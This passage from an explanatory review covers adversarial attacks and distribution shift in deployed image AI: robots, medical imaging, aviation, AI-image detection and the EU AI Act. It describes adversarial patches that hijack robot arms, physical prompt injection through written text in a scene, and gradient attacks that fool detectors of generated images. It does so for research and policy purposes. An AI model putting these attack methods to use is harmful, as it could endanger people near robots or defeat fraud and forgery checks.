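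Wang and colleagues tested the attack in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, running each task 100 times. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed.

| Attack and frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10 frames | 33.4 | 83.2 | 47.0 | 71.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 40 frames | 72.4 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 89.1 |
| Best earlier attack, 40 frames | 52.6 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 59.1 |

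A patch designed from the first 40 frames still worked much later in the long tasks, which can last 520 steps. The attack also markedly reduced success rates on real robots.

Some of the simulated runs would have failed without an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports controls on the same benchmark for OpenVLA, one of the models Wang's group attacked. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The attack may therefore account for little of the 33.4% in the first row of the table, but the figures for 40 frames are far above what an ordinary obstruction would cause. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* caused failure every time when the attacker had the model, and 79.3% of the time with physical patches when the attacker did not. In a demonstration on a real arm, the patch drove the arm to a position the attacker chose and held it there. The arm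 resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and went back to the attacker's position when they returned it.

These results are more worrying than a wrong label on a photograph because the robot acts on the error. A single model turns the image into an action, so a robot arm also lacks some of the protection that a commercial car gets from its memory and separate planning system. Attackers have begun to design patches that work on several such models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attaches the patch to the object the robot should handle and chooses its colours to maximise the change in the model's internal values just before the model computes a movement.

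An attacker may not need this mathematics. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes how written words in a scene can redirect camera-equipped robots, cars and drones without anyone hacking their software. The ability to read makes robots useful but also exposes them to this attack, a physical form of prompt injection. Defences are also moving from images to robots. Waseda's August list includes CertVLA, a certified defence of vision-language-action models against physical attacks.

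### Deliberate attacks on medical images

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues made the best-known argument for protecting medical classifiers from attack. They noted that American insurers and healthcare providers already argue over what insurers should pay for, and that some providers commit fraud. If an insurer used an image classifier to approve treatment, a dishonest clinic could alter a photograph of a harmless mole until the classifier classified it as cancer. The clinic controls the image file, so it could change every pixel by a tiny amount, which someone holding up a printed sign cannot do.

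There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone using an adversarial image to fool a medical system in clinical use, though the motive is plausible. A fraudster also has easier options, such as submitting another patient's photograph, which would work even against a perfectly robust classifier. Checking where an image came from would stop both kinds of fraud. Researchers still study adversarial attacks on medical images, and Waseda's August 2026 list includes a paper on using text prompts to generate them for chest X-rays.

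### New hospitals, scanners and patients

Medical imaging models regularly face distribution shift because images vary between hospitals. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues that a model's accuracy is specific to the hospital where it is used, since it depends on the scanner, its settings, the staff and the patients. WILDS had measured a drop in accuracy on tissue slides from new hospitals in 2020.

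In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how moving a classifier to a new hospital affects different groups of patients. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or report no finding. They trained some in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to make them fairer or better at generalising. They then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

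Yang and colleagues first tested whether the networks had learned patients' age, sex and race as well as their diseases. They froze each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier on them, which predicted these attributes well. This does not prove that a network uses the information in its diagnoses, but networks whose features revealed more about an attribute tended to have larger differences in error rates between the corresponding groups. For age, this correlation was 0.82 when the task was to identify X-rays with no finding. Error rates differed between age groups by up to 30 percentage points.

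Special training could close these gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy. Group DRO, which had done poorly on most WILDS tasks, was one of the methods that worked. The improvement often disappeared at new sites. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair at new sites, and in three more the relation was weak. Overall accuracy was much more predictable, and networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too.

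Yang and colleagues traced the change in fairness with a simple identity:

gap at new site = gap at old site + (change in group A's error − change in group B's error)

One network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at nearly the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points. A hospital that checked the network's fairness only on the Californian data would have missed this gap.

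Choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston was therefore a poor way to get a fair one elsewhere. A better way was to choose, from the networks with good accuracy, the one whose features contained the least information about patients' attributes. There is less evidence on race than on age and sex because only the two largest American collections recorded race. Removing information about an attribute can also be wrong when the attribute is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

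Distribution shift can do the most harm where local data are scarce. *The Case for Local AI Development* discusses imported software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa, whose lungs may look different from those in the training images. Extra training images can help with some shifts. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes training a classifier with generated images, much as researchers did for CIFAR-10, and testing it on X-rays from another institution.

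### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals can't test for every future change, so they also need to notice when a model stops working. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations. It warns that this is not an estimate of how many clinical tools will get worse, because the combinations came from several fields.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) is a rare account of medical imaging algorithms in practice. Their team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own algorithms into use. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one that measures body composition accounts for over three quarters of the runs. Most of the algorithms outline organs or clean up images, and people check the results.

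The team released its first algorithm in 2019 but began systematic monitoring only in 2024. It now counts runs and failures every week and compares scanner settings and patient characteristics with those in the development data. An alert goes out if a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before.

Weekly counts for two algorithms fell to zero because the algorithms had stopped receiving images, not because they had become less accurate. In one case, staff had changed the text label attached to a type of scan, so the hospital's software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer system had cut the algorithm off, and the team retired it because another model could do the job.

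A third problem more closely resembled distribution shift. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing on scans from a new kind of CT scanner. Individual error reports showed no pattern, but the yearly review traced the crashes to very large images and very thin slices. Specialists took a median of 19 minutes to finish a case when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed. Some jobs ran for more than an hour before crashing. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than half a millimetre, and started developing a new model.

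Such crashes are easy to count, but a person has to spot an outline that is plausible but wrong. For three of the algorithms, the team keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, so it can measure errors directly. Most hospitals probably do less. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

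An image classifier is harder to monitor when no person also looks at the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems in the United Kingdom that would clear healthy patients without a radiologist, and suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays. The selection would have to be large, because if one in 1,000 cleared X-rays showed a serious illness, a check of 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of finding none.

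### What the US Food and Drug Administration recommends

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the agency did not require makers to test a model at outside hospitals and relied on the makers' own assessments.

The FDA's guidance since then makes recommendations, and makers may take other approaches. Guidance finalised in December 2024 lets a maker describe planned changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can update the model within the plan's limits without a new application. This helps with distribution shift because a maker can retrain a model for new scanners without repeating the whole approval process.

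An FDA draft from January 2025 covers a device's whole life. It recommends test data that are separate from the development data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results for subgroups and planning how to monitor performance in use. Its cybersecurity section lists altered inputs and poisoned training data among the threats. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

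### Aircraft

Aviation regulators ask for more evidence before a system enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its latest guidance on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. It also asks them to estimate how well the model will perform on new data, test its stability when inputs change slightly, and detect inputs outside the defined conditions during flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

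All four lines of image research are relevant here, verification most closely. EASA and the aerospace company Collins studied how mathematical proofs could support approval. Verifiers help much less with camera-based landing systems than with small collision-avoidance networks, because nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like in every kind of weather. Developers of these landing systems have to rely more on tests, backup sensors and limits on when pilots may use them.

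### Detecting AI-generated images

People trying to get a fake photograph past software that detects AI-generated images have reason to make only small changes, because they want the photograph to look the same. This fits the small-change threat model much better than most of the cases Gilmer and colleagues examined in 2018.

One kind of detector uses part of an image generator. Many generators work with a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network then expands to full size. The detector compresses and expands the suspect image x and measures what has changed:

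error(x) = distance between x and its reconstruction

A generated picture usually passes through the network almost unchanged because the same network produced it. A real photograph loses more detail, so the detector flags images with a low reconstruction error. The method needs no training, but an attacker who has the network can use its gradients to find small changes that raise the error. Roman Demchenko, Jonas Ricker and Asja Fischer call such detectors "inherently vulnerable" to adversarial examples in the title of a paper on Waseda's August 2026 list.

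If an image generator marks its own pictures, viewers don't have to guess from appearance whether a picture is AI-generated. According to the law firm VdA, EU rules that require providers to mark AI-generated content apply from 2 December 2026. But people can try to remove the marks, and someone running their own generator may never add one.

### Robustness in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. They must cope as well as possible with errors and unexpected conditions. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples, both of which the article explicitly mentions. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum score, so what counts as appropriate will have to be defined through technical standards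 and individual assessments.

The duty in Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Commission proposed delaying it along with other obligations, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, and the final changes are now in force. For systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That list includes some uses of face recognition, such as identifying people at a distance, but not systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, and Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives medical devices as an example.

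The EU AI Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. However, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Carmakers will therefore probably encounter the concept of adversarial robustness in vehicle regulations and ISO standards.

### How much comes from the earlier research

The studies of signs and robots continue the research of 2014 to 2022 most directly. Their attackers still use gradients to find a harmful pattern, but they are limited by what someone can print and put in front of a camera instead of by how much they can change the pixels. Yang and colleagues took their training methods and their comparison of performance at old and new sites from that period's research on distribution shift.

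Much of the everyday work in these fields draws little on robustness research. The Mayo team monitors its algorithms with control charts and statistical tests that date from the 1920s and 1930s, and it fixed its worst failure by changing which scans it sent to the model. Carmakers rely on a sign's remembered position, which no image benchmark measures because each test picture is classified separately. The safety standards developed from older methods for analysing hazards. Engineers have adopted the researchers' descriptions of how models fail, and regulators now name adversarial examples in law and guidance, but there is much less evidence that the defences developed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have reached products.
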